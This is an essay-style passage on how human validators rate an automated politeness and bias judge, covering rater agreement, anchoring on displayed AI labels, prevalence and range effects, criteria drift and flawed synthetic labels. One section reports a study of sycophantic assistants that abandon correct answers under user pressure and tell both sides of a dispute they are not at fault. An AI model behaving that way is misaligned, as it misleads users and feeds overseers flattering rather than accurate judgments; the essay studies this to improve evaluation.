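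The Stanford corpus allows a rough estimate of how closely two raters agree on politeness itself. The researchers standardised each rater's scores, so the average of five scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 if the scores were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The reported standard deviation is 0.7. The variance of such an average is $(1+4r)/5$, where $r$ is the correlation between two raters, so $r$ is roughly 0.36. Because the reported value is rounded, $r$ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.45. With $r$ at 0.36, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.74 between the averages of two panels of five raters, and about 0.92 for two panels of 20.

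Averages work especially well for comparing large groups of texts. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used their classifier to score about 400,000 requests, including the ambiguous ones they had left out of its test. When they repeated their comparisons of status and politeness using human ratings alone, they found the same pattern. The broadband company can therefore get a usable answer about whether this month's model is ruder than last month's, even from validators who often disagree about single replies.

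An average politeness rating can hide disagreement that matters when deciding whether to send a particular reply. Suppose ten validators all give one reply a 3, while another reply gets five 1s and five 5s. Both average 3, so an automated judge that returns 3 for each matches the averages exactly, even though half of the validators gave the second reply the rudest possible rating. An average can also hide a small group that objects strongly. If nine validators give a reply a 4 and one gives it a 1, the average is 3.7, which looks safe, although one customer in ten might complain.

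Standardising scores stops a severe rater from dragging down the average, but it also removes information about how polite the replies are overall, because it sets each rater's average to zero. If every reply in the validation set were rude, the least rude ones would still get positive scores. The company therefore couldn't use these scores to enforce a rule that blocks any reply rated below 3.

Finally, an average may be stable but still wrong for the people whose judgments matter. Another panel of American MTurk workers would probably reproduce the Stanford averages fairly well, but that would be little evidence of how customers in Manchester or Mumbai would take the same requests. Adding validators from the same pool makes the average more precise, but no more applicable to people outside that pool.

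The company can keep most of the lost information by recording the whole distribution of ratings. It could then have the judge predict what share of readers would give a reply a 1 or a 2, and set a limit on that share. Measuring this share takes more validators per reply than measuring an average. If 10% of customers would find a reply rude, a panel of five will include none of them 59% of the time.

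### Whether courtesy hides other faults

Validators may disagree about exactly how polite a reply is and still all let its politeness affect their other ratings. For example, a warm reply that wrongly refuses a refund could get a better score for accuracy or fairness than a curt one that makes the same mistake. Two sets of experiments are relevant, although neither isolates this effect.

In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, 156 people and three models that are now old, including GPT-4o, wrote replies to the requests for feedback. Some instructions asked for accurate feedback, some for kind feedback, some for both, and some gave no aim. Another 156 people then saw a scenario and two replies and chose the one they preferred. They chose the model's reply over the human one in 66% of trials.

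The evaluators saw the speaker's opinion as a number of hearts, so they could tell whether a reply was honest. When choosing between a reply written for that opinion and one written for a different opinion, they picked the latter in 29% of trials with human replies and 24% of trials with model replies. Some of these choices are harmless, since a reply written for two hearts may also suit three. But Zhao and Hawkins suspect that evaluators sometimes ignored the speaker's opinion and aim and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

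One of their examples shows how inaccurate a nice reply can be. The speaker has given a friend's poem zero hearts and wants to be both kind and informative. The model's reply opens with "I loved the effort" and mentions a lot of potential before saying that the rhythm needs work. The human reply is no more candid, calling the friend talented and promising that more effort will make the poem superb. Choosing between the replies by tone would not tell an evaluator which was more truthful.

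The model's advantage was largest, at about 72%, when the aim was to be accurate without necessarily being kind. Evaluators may have rewarded softness that the aim didn't call for. The models may also have given clearer feedback, since evaluators recognised the aim of a reply more often when a model wrote it than when a person did. Politeness strategies alone don't explain the choices, because preferred and rejected replies used a similar mix of them.

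Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied sycophantic assistants, which agree with users and flatter them. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without these instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the assistant to accept a wrong answer. In a separate experiment, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, and then rated that version.

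| Version | Correct after pressure | People's ratings out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Respect 4.47 |

The objective version scored significantly lower on respect and satisfaction than each of the others, although it was instructed to be "direct and respectful, not combative". Adding sycophancy to the ordinary model did not significantly raise its scores, perhaps because it already agreed with users much of the time.

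These ratings would mislead a developer who took approval as a sign of accuracy. But they don't show that courtesy hid errors from participants, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy topics had no correct answers. The instructions also changed agreement and warmth together. The objective version was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and the sycophantic ones to be warm and validating, so participants may have disliked the disagreement, the plainer manner or both.

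The question about respect adds to the uncertainty because people rated whether the assistant had treated "my viewpoint" respectfully. Someone could reasonably give a lower score to an assistant that kept criticizing their viewpoint, even if its wording was courteous. A company that asks customers whether the model respected them may partly be measuring whether they got the answer they wanted.

In another automated test, Naveed and Fain described the same personal conflict from each side and asked who was to blame. The strongly sycophantic version of the model told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of 1,591 pairs, compared with 19% for the objective version and 25% for the ordinary model. Either answer might seem considerate to the person receiving it, and a validator who saw only one could not notice the contradiction.

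The broadband company could test whether courtesy affects its validators' other ratings by preparing four versions of a reply about a refund. Two would give the correct date and two a wrong one, and one of each pair would include a warm apology. Different validators would see each version with the customer's record, rate its accuracy and give it an overall score. If they catch the wrong date less often when the reply includes an apology, the apology is making the error harder to notice. If they catch it equally often but give the warm version a higher overall score, they have noticed the error and forgiven it.

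## What happens when validators see the machine's label first

The broadband company's validators have so far rated replies without knowing the judge's verdict. The company could save them work by showing the verdict beside each reply and asking them to confirm or correct it. But validators may then anchor on the verdict, or show what engineers call *automation bias*, going along too readily with a machine's mistakes. These effects can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

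### Four routes to a wrong rating

Suppose a customer who has waited three weeks for a refund gets the reply "Send the receipt". The automated judge has given it a 4 for politeness. A validator working alone would give it a 2, as most customers would.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made anchoring famous in 1974, explained it as *insufficient adjustment*. A validator who sees the machine's 4 starts there, moves down, and stops at the first score that seems acceptable, perhaps a 3. On this account, validators partly correct wrong scores, and the source of the score hardly matters, so even a number from a dice roll would shift their ratings toward it. A yes/no question has no halfway point, so a wrong label would mainly sway validators who were already unsure.

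A validator may instead *defer* to the judge, thinking it knows more about customers than they do. They would then enter the full 4. Deference should be strongest in people who think highly of AI and should fade once they catch the judge making mistakes.

Tired validators may also let a wrong label stand to save effort, because confirming a score takes one click, while correcting it may take a new score and a written reason. The extra work should discourage mistaken corrections as well as needed ones. Paying validators for accuracy ought to help.

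Finally, a validator may show *confirmation bias*, treating the 4 as a hypothesis and looking for evidence that supports it. Such evidence is easy to find because "Send the receipt" contains no insult or sarcasm. Extra time may not help, since a validator who studies the reply longer may become surer of the wrong score.

### How far suggested labels move people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much displayed labels influenced people on a task with no single right answer. They had 410 crowd workers read excerpts from community conversations and tick the themes that applied. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

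A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, and each group saw them in a different form: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or coloured highlights on the answer options. Each person took part in only one condition. Schroeder and colleagues also ran the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. (Both models are now old.)

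The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that people also chose.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the speakers' motives. People who labeled without suggestions found only four excerpts in which someone had based a health decision on data, making reliance on data the rarest of three personal motives. People who saw the plain-text suggestions found 19, which tied that motive for second place. A health department could plan a different vaccination campaign depending on which labels it used.

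People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to save time. The average was 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without. Some of the increase may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups how good the suggestions were. The assisted groups also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple questions that tested their understanding. A company therefore can't take its validators' confidence as a sign that they are checking labels well.

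The study then used the assisted labels as the standard for scoring the models that had suggested them. It scored each label with *F1*, which ignores cases where the model and the people both leave a label out:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of excerpts to which both the model and the people gave the label, $b$ the number to which only the model gave it, and $c$ the number to which only the people did. The models' labels stayed the same, but GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone to 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

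These results don't show how often people accepted a wrong label, because the excerpts had no answer key. Some of the shift may be an improvement, since a person scanning 20 options can easily overlook one. But a developer who wants to know whether a model recognises a theme learns little from people who have already seen its answer. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence and that experts might resist more.

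Telling people that the tags came from AI made little difference, so respect for AI in particular probably wasn't the main reason they followed the tags. They may still have deferred, because "Suggested tags" sounds as if it comes from someone who knows the task. All five people agreed with a suggestion most often when the interface highlighted it, which fits the idea that people take the easiest option.

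### A team that went back to displayed labels

Two annotators in Poland seemed to be affected much less. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents dichotomic prompting, an efficient way to classify text by asking a model a separate yes/no question about each label. For training data, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "ironic" and "offensive". The two annotators then checked a sample.

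For the first 40 texts, the annotators saw the model's labels and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70% to 80% of labels. Langner and colleagues then had the annotators work without seeing the model's labels. They report that the work took about 50% longer and that agreement fell only slightly, though they give no figure for the drop. They showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

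The choice would be reasonable if the labels had little influence, but the evidence for that is weak. The original range is ten points wide, so a fall of five points might count as slight. The annotators had also just worked through 40 texts seeing the model's labels and having no written definitions. They could have learned how the model used the label "ironic" and followed that usage in their blind ratings, which would make those ratings less independent than they look.

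Showing the labels also saved little time. If a text takes four minutes with the labels displayed, doing all 160 blind would take each annotator a little over five extra hours. That seems worthwhile to check labels that were later used to train four smaller models. A compromise would have been to label 50 of the texts blind and report the agreement on those separately.

The team's procedure left it unable to tell from its final figures whether the model labels as well as a person. The team measured agreement using *positive specific agreement*, which has the same formula as F1. The annotators scored 0.79 with each other, while the model scored 0.82 with one and 0.80 with the other. A model that labels as well as a person could produce these scores, but so could a weaker model if both annotators had used its labels as a starting point.

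### Who lets wrong labels through

Counting missed errors requires a task with right answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each of 2,784 crowd workers saw ten tables. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements by hand, without using an AI, so that they could control the errors.

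Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things: whether people who rejected a value had to enter the correct one, whether the first three statements were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. They measured performance on the remaining seven statements, four of which were wrong.

People rejected fewer statements when they had to enter the right value, as the effort explanation predicts. They missed more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who only had to say that a value was wrong, and the difference was not significant in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

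The broadband company would get the same effect if its validators had to write a reason whenever they disagreed with the judge. Agreement would rise even though the validators' ability to judge the replies hadn't changed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group check the labels and another correct the wrong ones. For politeness, the company could have validators type a score for every reply, even when it matches the judge's.

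The bonus made no meaningful difference. That counts somewhat against laziness as an explanation, but the sum was small and most people had no chance of winning it.

The accuracy of the first three statements didn't matter either. If people trust a system according to its record, three errors in a row should make them more suspicious. But nobody told the participants which statements were wrong, so anyone who missed the errors had no reason to change their mind. The result doesn't show that validators would keep trusting a judge after learning that it had failed.

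Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. This is the best sign in the experiment that people deferred to the machine. The participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably, so a company that recruits crowd workers without asking about AI should expect a fairly trusting group.

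The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the suggestions are wrong, though. Most were wrong in this experiment, which favoured validators who readily objected. As a hypothetical example, Validator C catches 75% of wrong labels and rejects 25% of correct ones, while Validator D catches 65% of wrong labels and rejects 15% of correct ones. If four in seven labels are wrong, C is right 75% of the time and D 74%. If the judge is right on 180 of 200 replies, C is still right 75% of the time, but D is right 83%. A company that mainly wants to find the judge's errors might still prefer C.

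### From emissions tables to tone and bias

The effects of effort and attitude are likely to carry over to ratings of bias and politeness, because people in any task can avoid extra typing or trust a machine too much. The rate at which people catch errors probably won't carry over, because it varied enormously with the kind of error.

Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding a definition. In another table the value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants got it right.

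Mistakes about bias mostly resemble the errors of definition. If the judge passes "You may want to ask a grandchild to help with the router settings", the validator has no table to check the verdict against. They have to decide whether a well-meant assumption about age counts as bias, and the label "not biased" gives them a ready answer. Still, the 31% figure doesn't show how much harm displayed labels do, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. The misses may come mainly from the difficulty of the tables.

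Politeness is even less like emissions data, because a reply contains no fact that would correct a validator who would have given it a 2 but accepts the judge's 4. This may be one reason the suggested themes in the conversation study influenced people so much.

The company can't detect the problem by timing validators, since participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. It would learn more by deliberately including some wrong labels, as Dietz and colleagues propose for detecting validators who approve the judge's verdicts without checking them.

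### Judging before the label appears

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on criminal cases that tested whether people do better if they judge before seeing the machine's assessment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read seven witness statements about each of three defendants and judged whether the defendant was guilty. For each defendant, five statements clearly pointed to the same verdict, and the other two leaned towards it.

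Agudo and colleagues also showed participants an assessment that they thought came from an AI system. It was designed to match the statements in two cases and contradict them in the third. One group had to confirm or modify the assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group gave their own judgement first. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, especially when the assessment came first. This happened even though most of the evidence they saw plainly contradicted the assessment.

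The University of New Hampshire essay on human involvement in evaluation cites this work as showing that people who see the system's answer first usually agree with it blindly. This overstates the finding, since people can become less accurate without agreeing blindly. The experiment also concerned guilt, where the evidence clearly supported one answer, so the size of the effect may differ for politeness.

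Agudo and colleagues describe other experiments that point the same way. In one, people had to identify which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion from an AI did better than those who saw it first, though it still influenced them. In another, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate, then saw an algorithm's and revised theirs, were more accurate than both those who saw the algorithm's first and those who never saw it. People who judge first may therefore still benefit from good advice.

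A related experiment on criminal risk is more relevant to bias. Participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. People seem to accept a machine's verdict most easily when it fits their prejudices. If the judge wrongly passes "union agitators", a validator who already thinks of union organisers that way is the least likely to object, and seeing the judge's label first would make an objection even less likely.

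Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They see the system's assessment first and then confirm or modify it, which is the order these experiments give reason to avoid. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests deference but doesn't prove it. If the system rates most prisoners as low-risk and is usually right about them, officials could think carefully about each case and still nearly always agree. For the same reason, high agreement with an automated judge that passes nearly every reply doesn't prove that validators are deferring to it.

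### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Stating a view before seeing the machine's answer protects people less from its influence when they have little idea of the right answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 difficult questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw the answer of an early version of GPT-4, with a warning that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research.

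The participants knew little at the start. Their average initial estimates correspond to a probability of about 54% for the correct answer, barely better than a guess. Seeing the model's answer made them more confident in it, and researching the question made them more confident still. This happened even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right.

Participants chose the correct answer 74% of the time. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by copying them without any research. Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, and this group was right 73% of the time. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the model's wrong answers and thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the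 truth.

Many participants grew more confident when their research didn't contradict the model. One, who had accepted a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias.

Part of the rise in confidence may be reasonable, however. Suppose someone knows that the model is right 75% of the time, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the probability that the answer is right becomes

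$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

That person should become more confident, sometimes in a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that participants searched unfairly. It shows that someone who lacks the background to recognise a wrong answer can check it honestly for 20 minutes and still miss the error.

The experiment also had no group that skipped the initial estimate, so it can't show that judging first was useless. It does suggest that judging first has limited value, because a guess of 54% gives people little reason to stick with it once they see a confident answer.

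Validators are often better placed than these participants. Most people react to a curt reply without needing to research it. But judging whether "the regulator has now realised that our prices are fair" is biased is more like answering the legal questions, because the validator has to know whether anyone disputes the claim. If the automated judge has labelled the sentence unbiased, a validator who searches online may find the company's own press release and stop there.

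Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study in which people working with a model had outperformed what either did alone. They suggest that on factual questions, people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Deferring in this way works well for getting answers, but validators who did it while checking a judge would confirm its labels on the replies they couldn't assess. An "I can't tell" button would keep those cases out of the agreement rate.

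### Faults that people overlook without help

Supporters of displayed labels can reply that people working alone also make errors, many of them omissions. A judge that flags a sentence may help a validator see a fault they had missed. The evidence on biased wording gives this argument some support, because readers missed most of the biased words even when looking for them.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) reports such omissions at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators had labelled short sentences, in batches of more than 10,000, for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Gao and colleagues later had part of the material relabelled and compared the results. For eight of the nine labels, the original annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label, but for many labels they had found only about half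 of the cases. A model had caught several of the cases they missed, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

The true rate of omission was probably lower than these figures. Gao and colleagues deliberately relabelled about twice as many sentences on which a model and the original annotators disagreed as sentences on which they agreed. Suppose annotators find 90 of 100 vegetarian sentences and the model flags the ten they missed. A sample with all ten misses but only ten of the 90 successes would make it seem that the annotators had found half. The guidelines had also changed, so some of the "omissions" were correct under the old rules. A single annotator relabelled the sentences in each language, so the new labels may also contain errors.

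The models made different mistakes, relying too much on individual words. For example, they took any mention of "mom" to mean that the speaker was a parent. An automated judge of politeness might likewise flag every reply without a "please". Validators who saw its labels first would then miss fewer real faults but accept more false flags.

A team can benefit from a model's labels without showing them first. To avoid anchoring, Gao and colleagues revealed the model's output only after annotators had made their own judgement. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This method also preserves a record of what people noticed by themselves, which is lost if they see the labels from the start.

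The broadband company could do the same by locking each validator's rating before revealing the judge's. It should compare the judge with only the locked ratings. Revised ratings can go into an answer key, where the aim is to get each label right, but they aren't an independent check because the judge has influenced them.

The company also has to choose which disagreements to review. Suppose the judge flags 20 of the 200 replies as biased and a validator flags 15, with ten in common. If the validator reconsiders only the ten replies that the judge alone flagged, and accepts six of them, the number of biased replies rises from 15 to 21, and the validator gets no chance to withdraw a mistaken flag. If the validator also reviewed the five replies that only they had flagged, they might withdraw three of those flags, bringing the total to 18. The company should also have someone recheck a few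 replies that neither flagged.

A second reviewer may be better suited than the original validator to settle these disagreements. The company could show the reviewer both ratings without saying which came from the machine. The machine's reputation would then have no influence, and the reviewer would start from two conflicting ratings instead of one.

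## How the validation set itself shifts ratings

Even if the broadband company hides the judge's verdicts until its validators have finished, the validators still see the question, other replies and whatever the company has told them about the model. Any of these can change how they rate the same reply.

### Questions that name the fault

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure bias in LLM judges. They had a model rewrite pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained a superficially appealing feature, such as a confident tone, flattery or a citation. A judge that switches to the worse answer after the rewrite is biased toward that feature.

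This works only if the rewrites came out as intended. Two PhD students who work on language models therefore checked 100 rewritten pairs from the benchmark and 100 from a related training set. For each pair, they read a definition of the feature that the rewrite should have added and saw which answer was originally preferred. They then judged whether the feature was present and whether the preferred answer was still better if they ignored it. They found the feature in 95% of the benchmark pairs and 87% of the training pairs, and judged the preferred answer still better in 97% and 96%, respectively.

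Naming the fault suits this purpose, because raters can't confirm a specific edit without knowing what it was. The students still didn't confirm every edit, and in the training set they found the intended feature missing from 4 of the 14 answers that should have gained extra figures or technical terms.

But every pair in the sample was a rewrite, so the check doesn't measure how often the students would have seen a feature that nobody had added. Model answers often sound confident, and someone looking for a confident tone might find it in many unedited answers. Zhou and colleagues could have measured this by including unedited pairs. Their figures also don't show how many readers would notice flattery without first reading a definition of it.

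The students agreed with each other on 97% of pairs in both samples, but this figure covers only the question about quality, and nearly every answer to that question was yes. For the benchmark pairs, the published breakdown implies a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.65.

In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) invented conversations in which a model had supposedly made a derogatory claim about a social group, then tested whether the real model would go along with it. Four graduate students each rated 300 outputs as biased or unbiased, with the group and the claim shown beside each output. The researchers showed the claim to reduce the influence of the students' personal beliefs, and because the automated judges were given it too.

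If annotators are shown the claim that older people can't handle technology, they only have to decide whether the output supports it, not whether it is a prejudice. Even so, annotators with the same instructions reached kappas of only 0.54 and 0.55. Nobody rated the outputs without seeing the claim, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it helped or how many outputs the annotators would have recognised as biased without it. Annotators concentrating on one claim may also overlook a slur against another group.

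### The other replies in the set

Validators also compare each reply with the others they have read. In a *contrast effect*, one reply shifts the rating of the next in the opposite direction, so "Send the receipt" seems curt after a warm apology and harmless after an insult. In a *range effect*, people spread their ratings across the whole scale to fit the set, and may give the rudest reply a 1 even if it is fairly mild.

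The psychologist Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory predicts a rating from the set around it:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$ is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the set, on a scale from 0 to 1. $F$ is the share of items that rank below it, and $w$ is the weight people give to the range.

Suppose courtesy runs from 0 to 100, "Send the receipt" is at 40, and $w$ is one half. If a set of ordinary replies runs from 30 to 90, with a tenth of them below 40, $J$ is 0.13, or about 1.5 on the company's five-point scale. The company then adds insults so that it has enough rude replies to test. The set now runs from 0 to 90, with 35% below 40, and the rating of "Send the receipt" rises to about 2.6.

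An automated judge that scores each reply in a separate request, without the rest of the set, would give the same reply the same score in both sets. Its agreement with the validators would therefore depend partly on which replies the company had picked. Spearman's rank correlation could miss this problem because the replies keep roughly the same order. But if the company blocks replies that score below 2, the validators' ratings would lead it to block "Send the receipt" in the first set and allow it in the second.

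Giving each validator the replies in a different random order spreads contrast effects across the set. It doesn't reduce range effects, because everyone still sees the same extremes. The company can reduce range effects by keeping a few fixed examples of each score on the screen, so that a 1 means the same thing in every set.

### When faults are rare

A sample of real traffic will contain few rude or biased replies, and that rarity can change how people judge them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people often widen a category as its members become rare. When blue dots became rare, participants started calling some purple ones blue, and when threatening faces became rare, participants started to see neutral ones as threatening. In the task closest to a validator's, participants began to judge innocuous requests unethical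 when unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar widening in what people count as mental illness, though the effects were small.

People who search images for rare targets tend to make the opposite mistake. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. In signal detection theory terms, searchers' d-prime (how well they tell targets from other objects) stays about the same, but their threshold rises, so they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

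Much of the difference seems to come from feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that people widened the rare category when they received no feedback, but narrowed it when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep hearing that "no" was correct learn to expect "no", while those who keep answering "no" without feedback may start to doubt their own idea of the target.

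The widening is less consistent than the narrowing. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts who received feedback both became more reluctant to report abnormal blood cells when these were rare. Without feedback, rarity made no significant difference. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, novices reported them more readily and experts less readily.

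Validators usually work without feedback because the company has no answer key. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity cards, makes the same point about security staff, who would not be needed as screeners if anyone already knew the right answers. So when a set contains few rude replies, the company should expect its validators either to judge much as usual or to start marking borderline replies such as "Send the receipt" as rude.

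Validators are more likely to miss faults if they learn that faults are rare. They might learn this from the company's instructions, from training that corrects them one reply at a time, or from seeing the judge's verdict immediately after each rating is locked. Locking prevents the verdict from influencing that rating, but if the judge passes 19 replies out of 20, validators soon expect no faults in the next one. The company can avoid this by revealing the verdicts only after the whole batch is rated.

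Validators may also miss problems in long replies, because finding one presupposition in a page of text resembles searching an image, and they may give up too soon. All this is extrapolation, because these experiments used dots, faces, medical images and the like, not customer service replies.

When faults are rare, a small change in threshold can greatly change how many replies a validator flags. For example, a validator with a d-prime of 1.9, about the same as the two imaginary validators at the start, might rate 200 replies, of which 10 are biased. With a threshold halfway between the two bell curves, it flags about 41 replies, 33 of them wrongly. It flags 58 if the threshold is 0.3 standard deviations lower, and about 28 if it is 0.3 higher. The number of biased replies it catches varies only between seven and nine.

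A practice round can also set raters' threshold for flagging a reply. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets in a later block with few targets and no feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found lasting effects of this type. If half of the company's practice replies are biased, its validators will probably flag more of the real replies, catching more faults but also raising more false alarms.

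### What validators hear about the model

The company might tell its validators that the replies come from its "new, more courteous model". Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how such descriptions affect people's impressions of a model. They had 162 people in the United States each use one of six models to make an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first read a page introducing the model. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model and a third read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

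Before using a model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

Morabito and colleagues also asked what made impressions change during the session. Impressions improved when people felt that the model had met their expectations and when they grew more confident in working with it, but did not improve significantly with the quality of the work. These findings are weaker evidence than the effect of the description, because an impression of a model and a sense that it met expectations are two opinions about the same thing. The measure of quality was also noisy, which can hide a real link between quality and impressions.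 GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' scores did with each other.

These participants rated a model they had worked with, not single texts. A validator who reads "Send the receipt" can see the words being rated and may be less easily swayed by a description. Morabito and colleagues cite research closer to the company's situation, in which people rated content lower when it was labeled as AI-generated, regardless of its quality. The description's effects on how people worked were largest in the acronym task, which was the most open-ended. If openness explains this, a description may sway ratings of tone more than checks of fact. But the acronym task always came last, so the effect may have built up over time instead.

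Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them. The company could mix its model's replies with some from its own staff and an older model, without saying where each came from. Morabito and colleagues warn that people may still recognise a model by its style. The company could check whether the blinding worked by asking validators at the end to guess who wrote a few of the replies.

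### Standards that change along the way

Even if the question, the set and the description are neutral, validators may revise their criteria while reading, as the University of New Hampshire essay observes. Evaluation researchers call this *criteria drift*.

Suppose ten of the 200 replies suggest that an older customer ask a relative for help. A validator passes the first five as friendly, then notices that younger customers never get this advice and flags the other five. A judge that flags all ten will differ from the validator's ratings on the first five, although the validator would now flag those too. In this case the later standard is arguably better, so the company shouldn't treat all drift as error.

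The company can detect drift by repeating some early replies at the end. If a validator's answers change mostly in one direction, their standard has probably moved, since careless changes go in both directions. For example, if six of 20 repeated replies get a new answer and all six go from "fine" to "biased", carelessness is unlikely, because six random changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. The company can't tell from the repeats why the standard moved. The validator may have thought of a new criterion, or may have widened the category because biased replies were rare.

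One remedy is to use the first batch to work out the criteria, write them down, and have validators rate a fresh batch by the written version. The fresh batch matters because a team that keeps revising its criteria while looking at the judge's verdicts will end up fitting them to the judge, much as Huang and colleagues' rubrics came to fit Claude.

### Labels that only record an instruction

A company that needs more biased replies than its traffic provides can ask a model to write them. It may then count every reply it requested as biased on the basis of the request alone. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes how badly this can go wrong, in a case where all the judges were models.

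Ballı had two models, DeepSeek and later Gemini, write pairs of answers in Turkish, one faithful to a short text and one contradicting it. The same two models and a third, GLM, then judged which answer was faithful. On pairs written by DeepSeek, GLM was correct about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an established English benchmark. The 32-point gap looked like evidence that GLM judged Turkish poorly.

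The finding held up in every check Ballı tried. It first appeared with 50 pairs and persisted with 500, where the confidence interval was 60% to 68%. Ballı also proposed an explanation based on the models' training data, their competence in Turkish and the length of the answers. In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy was 61% on pairs written by DeepSeek and 100% on pairs written by Gemini, which suggested a real interaction between the writer and the judge.

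Ballı then read about 20 of DeepSeek's answers. A setting that limited the judges' output to five tokens (words or pieces of words) had also applied to DeepSeek and cut off its answers after a few words. None of the supposedly false answers was a proper false answer, since 81% were the start of a conversational opening such as "Of course", 12% were exact copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. When Ballı raised the limit, GLM's accuracy rose to 100% and the effect disappeared.

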